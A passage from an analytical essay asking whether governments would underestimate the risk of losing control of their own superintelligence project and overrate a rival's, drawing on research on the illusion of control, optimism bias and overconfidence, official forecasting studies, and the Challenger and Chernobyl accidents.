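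But a refusal to sell or swap a ticket is poor evidence of what someone believes about its chances. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them a different ticket plus a little money in exchange. Fewer than half agreed, although more than 90% accepted the same offer for a pen. The students were afraid they would regret the trade if their original ticket won, and further tests ruled out that they overrated its chance of winning.

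Some direct attempts to reproduce Langer's results have failed. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Kühberger and colleagues, who ran four replication experiments in 1995, all of which failed. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the largest test, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 participants. In most of them, some participants picked a number or a box, and a computer picked for the rest. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, those who chose averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. In another experiment, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number.

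To check that bets could reveal confidence, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which some numbers were more likely to win than others. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average, while those who couldn't bet 20 cents. When every number had the same chance, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

Choice did seem to matter when Klusowski and colleagues asked for probabilities. With three boxes, one of which held a prize, choosers gave their own box an average 35.6% chance and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. But about three quarters of participants gave their box exactly the odds expected by chance. The difference came from a minority who thought some boxes luckier than others and could take a lucky one only if they had a choice. Klusowski and colleagues conclude that choosing reveals beliefs people already hold and does not create an illusion. In *Illusion of Control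 or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) also found that choice had no effect, though more superstitious people held more irrational beliefs about gambling.

So running its own AI project probably would not, by itself, make a state overrate its control, though a state might run one because it already overrated its control.

Early success may be a more dependable source of the illusion than choice. In Langer and Roth's coin-tossing experiment, people who won often at the beginning thought themselves better at predicting the coin. Researchers repeated the experiment online with 289 people in 2022. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a replication database entry, records this attempt as successful, though with a smaller effect than expected, and a second attempt as mixed. A state might likewise grow too confident after controlling a series of weaker AI systems. The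 comparison is imperfect because controlling a weak system is at least some evidence about a stronger one, whereas winning a coin toss is no evidence about the next toss.

Langer's ticket results could also arise because people simply like outcomes to depend on themselves. Many experiments measure confidence by asking people to choose between a bet on their own performance and a bet with known odds. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that people in such experiments overstate their belief in themselves by 18% because they enjoy having control. It attributes at least 68% of apparent overconfidence to this preference, although another version of the paper gives 27%. An official might similarly prefer a danger created by the country's own engineers to an equal danger created by a rival's. In the model, this would raise W, the value of building the system first, without changing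 p, the state's estimate of its own risk.

The stakes in these experiments are also small. Klusowski and colleagues offered small prizes partly because earlier research had found the illusion easier to produce with stakes of 50 cents than $5. Perhaps people think more carefully when more depends on the answer, which would help the deterrent. But a difference between 50 cents and $5 is weak evidence about a decision that could destroy a country.

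### One's own risks and other people's

Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) is the classic study of optimism bias. He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones. Most of a group can have a below-average risk if a few members have a very high one, but accurate ratings would still average out to no difference across the group, so Weinstein concluded that the students were too optimistic.

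*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen's 2002 meta-analysis of 27 independent samples, found that people who thought they had more control over an event were also more optimistic about it. This fits the claim that officials who trust their engineers will expect accidents to happen elsewhere. It does not show that feeling in control causes the optimism, or that either is mistaken, since people with more control over a risk may in fact face less of it. The strength of the relationship also depended on participants' nationality and whether they were students, so it might be different among officials in Washington or Beijing.

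Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argue that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for statistical reasons. Suppose an illness strikes 10 people in 100, and all 100 know in advance whether they will get it. They rate their risk against the average on a scale from −3 to +3. Ninety correctly say that their risk is below average, and ten correctly say that theirs is above it. If the ninety answer −1, the ten would have to answer +9 for the ratings to average zero, because their risk is 90 percentage points above the average and the others' is only 10 below. The scale stops at +3, so the average is at best −0.6, and the group looks optimistic although everyone in it is right.

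Defenders of this research reply that the artefact mainly affects studies that average a whole group's comparisons, and that people can still be too optimistic when their predictions are checked against what happens to them. But the critics have weakened the case that people generally think they are safer than others. Harris, de Molière and colleagues looked for a tendency of this kind driven by what people want to be true, and did not find one (*Unrealistic comparative optimism*, 2017).

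The artefact cannot explain why two governments would each say their own AI project is the safer one, because at least one of them is wrong. But Weinstein's results with students are now a weaker reason to expect governments to make such claims.

*Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) suggests that people who compare their own chances with an average person's think mostly about their own and too little about the other person's. They therefore rate themselves less likely than others to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. By this reasoning, officials would think their own project less likely than the rival's to lose control of its AI if they regard loss of control as a freak accident, and more likely if they regard it as the usual result of building a superintelligence.

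### Overestimating weak control

Langer's experiments, and many that followed, used events that participants could not influence at all. Collins (2016), in a post also called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, points out that people in such a task can overestimate their control but can't underestimate it. To see whether people generally exaggerate their influence, researchers also have to study tasks that people can actually influence.

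*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) reports three studies of how people judge their own control. In Collins's account, a mouse click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time, and participants judged how much control they had. They overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that researchers had mostly found overestimation because they had mostly studied situations with little or no control.

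These data call for caution because, according to Moore, Francesca Gino handled all the data files for this paper, and there have been doubts about the data in some of her other work. Moore's account appears in Many Co-Authors, a project that followed those doubts and records who handled the data in papers written with her. He says he never had the raw data, but reports that a direct replication of the second study, which he and others had completed by April 2024, largely reproduced the result. Moore and Healy's review cites experiments from 1965 and 1979 in which people underestimated control that was high, so the pattern does not depend on the 2011 paper alone.

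For AI, this means that premise 2 is more likely to be true if control is weak. If a state would almost certainly lose control of a superintelligence, nearly any error in its estimate would make the project look safer than it is, which would weaken the deterrent when the danger is greatest. If control were easy, errors would mostly make the project look more dangerous, and the deterrent would stop projects that were fairly safe.

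How much this weakens the deterrent depends on the evidence officials have. In the model's example, cheating is worthwhile if officials think the risk is below 10%. Suppose the actual risk is 30%, and officials start with an estimate of 2%, based on their experience with weaker systems, then run tests that point to 30%. A weighted average falls below 10% only if the original 2% gets more than about 71% of the weight. Officials would therefore have to make a large error, but they could, because they might learn very little about a superintelligence from tests on weaker systems.

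If the tests were that uninformative, officials would be right to rely mostly on their starting estimate. They would underestimate the risk without being overconfident, because they would believe what their evidence supported. Better tests would help them, but warnings about optimism bias would not help much.

### Hard tasks

People often expect to do worse than others at something difficult. Moore and Healy mention a study in which the average participant estimated only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. The participants knew they were ignorant of the subject, but apparently gave less thought to their opponents' ignorance.

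Moore and Healy's explanation does not involve vanity or modesty. After a task, people have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how others did. They fill the gap with what they expected beforehand, and rely on that expectation more when they judge others. In their model, someone's score is the sum of how easy the quiz is and how well that person does relative to others. Let m be the score a person expected before the quiz and y the impression afterwards of what they scored. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

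own score = a·m + (1 − a)·y, where a = vE/(vS + vL + vE)

another person's score = b·m + (1 − b)·y, where b = (vL + vE)/(vS + vL + vE).

Here vS is the uncertainty about how easy the quiz is, vL is how much people differ, and vE is the error in a person's impression of their own score. Because b is larger than a, estimates of other people's scores stay closer to the original expectation.

With invented values of 4 for vS and 2 for each of the others, a is one quarter and b is one half. Suppose someone expected to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, found it very hard, scored 1 and has an accurate impression of that score. The formulas give an estimate of 2 for their own score and 3 for someone else's, so they overestimate their own score but think others did better. After an easy quiz on which they scored 9, they would put themselves at 8 and others at 7, underestimating their own score but thinking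 they did better than others.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes. The students were paid for accurately estimating their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table shows their averages after each quiz but before they learned the results. The last column corrects for any real difference between the two participants' scores, and a negative number means students placed themselves too low.

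| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students behaved as premise 2 says states do, but did the opposite of what premise 3 says states do. Their estimates of their own scores were no more accurate by the end of the 18 rounds. This was a small trivia experiment at one American university, but Moore and Healy's review found the same reversal in many earlier studies.

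Applied to AI, the theory implies that a state would think its rival more likely than itself to keep control. Suppose officials expected a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, but early work on their project suggests that the chance is only 50%. With the same weights as before, they would now put the chance at 60% for their own project and 70% for the rival's. In the model, with D at 9, they would then hold back if they thought there was more than a 6% chance that the rival was complying. If they put both projects' chances of control at 60%, that threshold would be about 17%. The hard-task reversal would therefore make an agreement easier to keep.

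That calculation applies to officials who have learned from experience that control is hard, and officials deciding whether to start a secret project have not had that experience. Before taking the quizzes, Moore and Healy's students expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for others. But they did not know whether the next quiz would be hard, and on the hard ones they averaged 0.71. They overestimated their scores much more before a hard quiz than after it. By analogy, the experiments suggest that a state would underestimate its own risk of losing control most when deciding whether to cheat, and would think its rival's risk was about the same.

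The pattern for rare dangers is different. Moore and Healy describe studies in which women greatly overestimated their risk of breast cancer but thought it lower than other women's. Chinese respondents did the same with SARS, as did smokers with lung cancer. If losing control of a superintelligence were in fact unlikely, officials might overestimate the danger of their own project and overestimate the danger of the rival's even more. Premise 3 would then be true and premise 2 false. For a given level of actual difficulty, the theory predicts that only one of these premises will hold on average.

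Individuals varied a lot around these averages. Within any single quiz, the students who most overestimated their own scores also tended to rank themselves too high relative to others. Moore and Healy regard this as almost automatic, because both measures rise with a person's estimate of their own score. So even if most states facing a hard problem ranked themselves below their rivals, the state that most overrated its own control would be the most likely to think itself safer than the others.

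Moore and Healy note that experienced drivers think they are better than average, while beginners think they are worse. A state whose developers find today's AI systems easy to manage might similarly rate itself above its rivals and keep that opinion when it starts work on a superintelligence. Both premises could then be true, but this is a conjecture that the quiz experiment does not test. Moore and Healy also say that their theory leaves out motives, so officials who badly want to win might make errors it does not predict.

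### Being too sure of an estimate

Overprecision was the one form of overconfidence that did not reverse when the quizzes became easier or harder. When Moore and Healy's students gave a range of scores with about 90% confidence, the actual score fell inside it 73% of the time, and only 55% of the time before the quiz, when they knew least. In earlier studies, people's 90% ranges often contained the right answer less than half the time.

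Being too sure of a risk estimate does not in itself make cheating more attractive in the model, because the expected payoff depends only on the average estimate of the risk. A state that is certain the risk is 7.5% would make the same immediate choice as a state that sees a 25% chance of a 30% risk and a 75% chance of no risk. With W at 1, D at 9 and a rival that is complying, each expects to gain 0.25 by cheating.

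The two states would act differently if they could run a test that revealed the actual risk before they built the system. The uncertain state would build if the test showed no risk and stop if it showed 30%, which raises its expected gain from 0.25 to 0.75. It would therefore accept a considerable delay to run the test. The state that is sure the risk is 7.5% would expect to learn nothing from the test and would start building straight away.

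## Whether leaders and governments overestimate their control

Within a government, engineers, analysts, ministers and the head of government may each estimate differently how likely a secret AI project is to escape control, and only some of those estimates reach the person who decides. One person's bias could shrink or grow on the way up. Much of the research on which happens concerns war, where leaders have often been sure of winning and then lost.

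### Confidence before wars

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) concluded in *Hawkish Biases* that almost all the biases psychologists had found favour hawkish decisions, meaning more suspicion and aggression and less willingness to compromise. They argue that when a leader hears advice from a hawk and a dove, bias makes the hawk's case sound better than it is. One of these biases is the illusion of control. Each side in a contest tends to believe that the result depends mostly on its own actions, even when it depends just as much on the opponent's. Stress also makes people prefer strategies that let them feel in control, even if the results are worse.

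*Overconfidence and War* (2004), by the political scientist Dominic Johnson, is about how such illusions lead states to fight. Kahneman and Renshon cite him for the point that wars generally begin when each side expects to win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%.

Kahneman and Renshon describe a 2006 wargame in which Johnson, Rose McDermott and others tested the link between overconfidence and war. The players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and not all of them were students. Each led a fictional country and, before starting, ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They were told to expect a bonus for winning, which they could do with several different strategies. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who launched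 unprovoked attacks were especially so, though the latter result was statistically significant only for men.

The game shows that overconfidence and aggression are correlated, but not that one causes the other, since some people may be inclined to both. Players ranked themselves against others, so the game is better evidence that states think themselves safer than their rivals (premise 3) than that they underestimate their own risk (premise 2).

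Real leaders are harder to study. Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, and they warn that hindsight makes it too easy to fault the reasoning of people who failed. Historians also write more about wars that happened than about leaders who judged the odds correctly and backed down, so the record probably overrepresents optimists. Still, politics may reward confidence. George W. Bush said of success, "You can't fake it. You have to believe it," a remark that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) quote at the start of a paper on confidence and aggression.

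### What rational governments could disagree about

Some political scientists doubt that mutual optimism explains war unless the source of the optimism can also be explained. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war is costly, there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose that two states dispute a territory worth 100, that a war would cost each of them 10, and that each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If each puts its own chance at 75%, each expects 65, and no division of 100 can satisfy them both. With these costs, optimism rules out a settlement only when the two estimates add up to more than 120%, rather than Johnson's 100%, because the costs of war leave room to agree.

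Fearon objects that two rational governments with the same information should agree on each side's odds of winning a war. If they disagree, either they know different things or at least one of them is reasoning badly. Different information doesn't fully explain a war, because the governments could share what they know and avoid it. They must also have a reason to mislead each other, such as hiding a weakness or bluffing for a better deal. Fearon's other explanation for war is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which requires no mistake about the odds. An AI agreement could collapse for that reason too, so its collapse would not show that anyone had overrated their control.

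Governments could have private information about AI, since each knows more than its rival about tests on its own systems. Their reasons for hiding it would differ somewhat from those in a war. A state that finds its systems hard to control would gain by telling its rival, because a frightened rival is less likely to cheat. But the rival would know that a state could make the same claim falsely to scare it off. A state that finds its systems easy to control has a reason to keep quiet, since a rival that knew this would expect it to cheat.

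Private information could therefore produce honest disagreement about the danger. It would not make governments underestimate the danger on average, because rational governments would sometimes receive bad news and believe it. Premise 2 requires errors that mostly understate the danger, so it depends on Fearon's other possibility, bad reasoning. *Fortune Favours the Bold* defends that possibility in the case of war and claims that biases are, if anything, stronger in groups, organisations and states than in individuals.

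### Testing officials' judgement

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of how national security officials judge uncertainty. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending advanced military education programmes, such as the US National War College. Most such programmes teach officers of about colonel rank, alongside civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In each survey, participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

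When the national security officials Friedman surveyed gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but they exaggerated the difference so much that 68% of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything. The pattern held in all nineteen groups, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and others. The officials were also about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online to take one of the same surveys, so careers in national security had apparently not reduced their overconfidence.

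This is overprecision, or too much certainty, not optimism. An official who thought a project would almost surely escape control would also be overconfident in Friedman's sense, and would be deterred more strongly than the evidence warranted. The finding supports premise 2 only for officials who already think the danger is small. Statements that participants gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. An official who put the risk at 8% would be under the earlier model's 10% threshold and would go ahead, but if that estimate were as unreliable as the ones in the survey, the risk could easily be three times as high. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered things like defence budgets, which officials knew something about, and many of its statements were true, while nobody knows how often attempts to control a superintelligence would fail.

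Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the probability of whatever a question proposes. He asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

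The wording of a briefing could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose officials say there is a 94% chance that the engineers will keep control of a system, which implies a 6% risk of losing it, while similar officials, asked whether the engineers will lose control, say 16%. Those answers are as inconsistent as the average pair in Friedman's experiment, and the two risks fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. People proposing a project would naturally ask whether it will work, and in this example that framing gives the lower risk estimate.

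Friedman acknowledges that his survey participants would put more effort into a real decision, but he argues that first impressions still matter because they anchor later analysis and officials often have to decide quickly. He also cannot say whether the results apply to countries such as China, which do not send officials to these programmes. Kahneman and Renshon mention a study in which Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so culture might make some difference.

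### Cautious analysts

Real intelligence reports give a different picture. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a country would decide to launch a war within six months. For 94% of the forecasts, they had given what actually happened a probability above 50%.

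The analysts were too cautious. On average, their estimates were about 8 percentage points closer to 50% than their record justified. They were more cautious about hard questions than easy ones, whereas laboratory experiments usually find overconfidence on hard questions. They were also more cautious about questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that had unclear outcomes or no number attached, but adding them back with middling scores did not change the results much. A later study of verbal forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found good accuracy and too little confidence.

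Caution of this kind would protect the deterrent. An analyst whose estimates lean towards 50% will overstate a 12% risk and might call a 90% risk 80%, but will never estimate a risk at below 10% when the evidence puts it above 10%. The downside would be that states sometimes gave up fairly safe projects.

Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they were accountable for their forecasts. Managers reviewed each number and had the final say, and analysts normally consulted other experts while drafting. Nobody questioned Friedman's participants about their answers. The two results are therefore compatible, and the same person might be rash in a survey but careful in a report.

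Other studies of American intelligence have mixed results. Friedman reports that Nicholas Miller found US estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons quite overconfident at first but better over time, and that Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found 99 forecasts overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

More importantly, Mandel and Barnes's analysts, unlike officials in a secret AI project, were forecasting other countries' behaviour and had no stake in the result. Mandel and Barnes contrast them with doctors and lawyers, who try to bring about the outcomes they predict. A doctor, for example, may not question a forecast if the patient recovers.

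A study of people in that position, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, compared trial leaders' forecasts for their own trials with the outcomes. The averages were as follows.

| Outcome | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Trial met its main scientific goal | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Trial recruited enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
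| Trial closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The leaders were most wrong about recruitment and timing, which they could influence, and least wrong about whether the treatment worked, which was mostly outside their control. This fits the illusion of control, although people also underestimate delays for other reasons. Keeping control of an AI system would probably feel to its builders more like running the trial than waiting to see whether a drug works.

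### The shuttle estimates

A government that relied on careful analysts could still go wrong if their caution did not reach the leader. The numbers that Mandel and Barnes studied appeared only in internal drafts, not in the finished reports that policymakers read. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners thought the operation had about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

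The space shuttle is a well-documented case in which managers estimated a much lower risk than engineers did. The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights.

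Feynman collected separate estimates for the shuttle's main engines.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Some engineers, like the managers, seem to have underestimated the risk. The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they were far more optimistic than NASA's own. The consultant, who had the least to gain from a low estimate, was the most worried. Feynman made a rough calculation from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, the length of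 500 missions, so he thought the risk was at least about 1 in 500, before counting faults that NASA already knew about.

The official figure could drift so far from this one without anyone lying. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Officials took the shuttles' safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA also loosened its standard for cracks in the engines' turbine blades. It first counted a crack as a failure, but later counted only a complete fracture, and by that standard no engine had failed. Feynman thought the pressure of the launch schedule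 drove these changes, each time with an argument that seemed logical.

He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they did not talk enough to their engineers. The difference hardly matters for the loss-of-control deterrent, because a president acts on whatever figure the head of an AI project passes on. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a state even if everyone who understands the system estimates the danger correctly.

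NASA's managers also made a large error, underestimating their risk by a factor of a thousand. In the earlier model, even with the larger catastrophe, underestimating a 30% risk by a factor of a little more than thirty was enough to make cheating worthwhile. NASA's risk was smaller, however, and smaller risks are easier to overlook. As Feynman pointed out, if the danger is not tiny, a reasonable number of trials will produce near misses that anyone can count. A 30% risk should therefore be harder to explain away than a 1% risk, provided that the trials involve systems similar to the one that matters, which might not be the case for a superintelligence.

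NASA handled its flight software much better. A separate group tested the programmers' work as a customer would, trying to find faults. Errors turned up at that late stage only about six times in the programme's history, and NASA investigated each one seriously. Feynman saw none of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary.

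### Groups and secret projects

An AI project's leaders would discuss the risk with other people, who might correct their misjudgments. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether discussion has this effect in three large experiments and, according to Friedman, found that individual biases persist in groups. The other research he reviews has more mixed results. Groups whose members bring different information can reduce bias, while groups of people who already agree tend to become more extreme.

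A secret project would probably resemble the second kind of group. Its leaders would want few people to know about it and would look for staff they trusted, which would tend to exclude sceptics. They could still appoint an internal team to look for flaws, as NASA did for software, and a government that feared losing control would have good reason to do so. But the broad consultation that Mandel and Barnes think kept Canadian analysts careful could expose the project. Staff members' careers would also depend on the project, and if it were cancelled, they might not be able to tell a future employer what they had worked on.

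Dissent might still reach a leader, because intelligence agencies, finance ministries and rival laboratories compete for attention and some of them would be glad to see the project fail. Whether it helps depends on how the leader weighs it. If Kahneman and Renshon are right that bias makes hawks sound more convincing than they should, a leader can hear both sides and still give too much weight to the people who want to build.

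### From winning wars to controlling a technology

Evidence about war applies only partly to AI. At most one side can win a war, so if both sides expect to win, at least one is wrong. Two states that expect to control their own AI systems could both be right or both be wrong, and comparing their estimates would not show which. Leaders also have some idea of how often they are likely to fail in war, because even a general who knows nothing about the enemy knows that many armies lose.

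The American occupation of Iraq is a closer parallel than the invasion. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that the military could easily stabilise the country after toppling Saddam Hussein. They were right that they could defeat his army, but they overestimated their control of what came afterwards. An official who assumed that a team able to build a superintelligence could also manage it would make the same mistake.

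People learn to estimate risks accurately mainly when they get quick, frequent feedback on their estimates. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives weather forecasters as an example. A government would have no such practice with superintelligence. Feedback on weaker systems might help, or it might make officials overconfident, as NASA's officials became when shuttles returned safely with damaged seals.

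Premise 2 is therefore plausible for governments, but the evidence does not establish it as a general rule. It is most plausible when leaders get their risk estimates from the people building the system, and least plausible when the estimates come from analysts with no stake in the project. Secrecy makes independent analysis harder to get, so a covert racer is more likely than most governments to underestimate its own risk. There is much less evidence about how large the error would be. The shuttle programme shows that an organisation full of competent engineers can be wrong about risk by a factor of a thousand, but it is one case, and it may not be typical because Feynman studied it after a shuttle had been lost.

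## Why a rival's system looks more dangerous than one's own

NASA's managers misjudged a machine they owned, even though they had its test records. A government judging a rival's secret AI project has no such records, so it has to rely on assumptions about the rival. According to premise 3, those assumptions make the rival's project look riskier than the government's own. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, students thought they did worse than others on hard tasks, but they were comparing themselves with strangers, so the result may not apply to governments judging enemies.

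### Explaining someone else's accident

A driver who skids into a ditch tends to blame the ice, but may think the next driver who does it was going too fast. Psychologists call this the actor–observer asymmetry: people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. It affects estimates of risk because circumstances usually change more than character does. If a rival lost control of an AI system because its engineers are reckless, a state with careful engineers can carry on as before. The state can also carry on if its own engineers lost control because of a freak combination of events, since that combination is unlikely to recur.

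In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods describe a similar habit in organisations. People reviewing an accident elsewhere concentrate on the differences, real and imagined, between that place and their own, and so learn little from it. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire during maintenance in a large high-technology factory. Safety systems detected it and put it out by cutting off the chemical supply. The company was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of this warning.

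No two sites are identical, so anyone who wants to find differences between them can. Those differences matter only if they are related to the cause of the accident. If a maintenance crew started a fire by skipping a step, a factory with different machines whose crews also skip steps is no safer.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down, killing nobody. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Each superpower therefore had to decide what the other's accident implied about its own reactors.

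Just after Three Mile Island, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* quoted Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a leading promoter of the reactor type used at Chernobyl. He said that such an accident "can only happen in a capitalist country", where profits come before safety. The quotation comes from *The Myths of Yablokov*, a mid-1990s article by the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson and a colleague, on the Sakharov Foundation's site. Wilson, who was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week, told his hosts that the remark was political and that no scientist or engineer should believe it. He predicted a really bad Soviet accident within a decade.

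Wilson was writing about fifteen years later, but there is earlier evidence that Aleksandrov's view was common. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry*, part of a 1981 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet press blamed the accident on irresponsible, profit-seeking firms and assumed that Soviet planners, who had no profit motive, would look after the public.

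This explanation rests on the character of an economic system. It was partly reasonable, because firms under commercial pressure do cut corners, but Soviet managers had deadlines too. In *Leaking the Nuclear News* (1986), a British magazine article, the journalist Bohdan Nahaylo described a critique of Chernobyl that a Ukrainian newspaper had printed a month before the explosion. He gathered from it that officials hurrying to meet the state's construction schedule had ignored defects in the first reactor and repeated them in later ones, including the one that exploded.

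The International Atomic Energy Agency held a conference on Chernobyl in Vienna in August 1986. Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told reporters at the time that he didn't "see a lot of relevance to American systems", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*. He pointed out that large American reactors sat inside massive steel and concrete containment structures, which Chernobyl lacked. The chain reaction in the Soviet design could also race out of control under some conditions.

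The differences Denton cited were more relevant than Aleksandrov's, because they concerned how the accident had happened and why so much radiation escaped. But some of the causes that Soviet delegates described in Vienna had little to do with reactor design. The operators had broken written procedures while rushing to finish a minor, unauthorised test. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, thought they were negligent because they had grown complacent at a plant with the best reliability record of the fifteen Soviet units of its type. A good record could make American operators complacent too, as it had NASA's managers before they lost Challenger, three months before the Chernobyl accident.

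Soviet explanations blamed circumstances more for Chernobyl than for Three Mile Island. A Soviet account in the CIA's declassified files attributes the Chernobyl accident to "a combination of several unlikely events". In a 1990 interview with the magazine Ogonek, Aleksandrov blamed an ignorant experiment that nobody had told him about. Andronik Petrosyants, another senior nuclear official, said after the accident that Soviet energy officials were convinced the design was safe and had begun building a fifth reactor at the site, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Blamed at Chernobyl to Be Tried Soon*.

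Soviet officials fit the pattern imperfectly, because they blamed their own operators and planned to put some on trial. But blaming a few individuals still protects the design from criticism. Wilson and his colleague wrote that Legasov had blamed operator error alone, whereas the newspaper reported from Vienna that the Soviet delegates also admitted design flaws. Wilson may have remembered the Soviet account as more one-sided than it was, so the Aleksandrov quotation should be treated with some caution too.

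### Who drew lessons for home

Some officials did learn from the other side, but Soviet designers had probably decided to put new reactors inside containment structures before Three Mile Island. The Los Angeles Times, in *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest*, reported that the accident persuaded the Soviets to do so. But on 27 July 1979, only four months after the accident, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie (1979) wrote to Wilson that the Soviets had more or less standardised on a reactor with full containment. Time, in *Soviets Go Atomaya Energiya*, described one already under construction at Novovoronezh, and that reactor started up in 1980.

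There is better evidence from after Chernobyl. Thirteen Soviet specialists spent two weeks visiting American nuclear sites, including Three Mile Island. Their leader, Alexander Lapshin, said that Soviet methods of estimating the probability of accidents had to reach the American level (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Experts Laud U.S. Nuclear Safety*). But the Soviets had just had an accident of their own. Fred Bernthal, an NRC commissioner who led an American group to the Soviet Union, said that Three Mile Island had "chastened" the Americans and that the Soviets were now going through much the same thing (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*). Denton likewise said that nearly every American plant now had simulators for training operators, which had been much rarer before Three Mile Island.

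Both countries therefore seem to have learned more from their own accident than from the other's, as one would expect if distancing through differencing were common. However, this is only one pair of accidents, and the evidence is mostly what a few officials told reporters, whom officials usually want to reassure.

### Public confidence and private doubt

Two documents written within weeks of each other show how far Soviet public statements could differ from private ones. In June 1983, Boris Semenov, a deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency writing in a personal capacity, wrote in *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* that the type of reactor used at Chernobyl had more than 1,000 separate cooling circuits, which made a serious loss of coolant "practically impossible".

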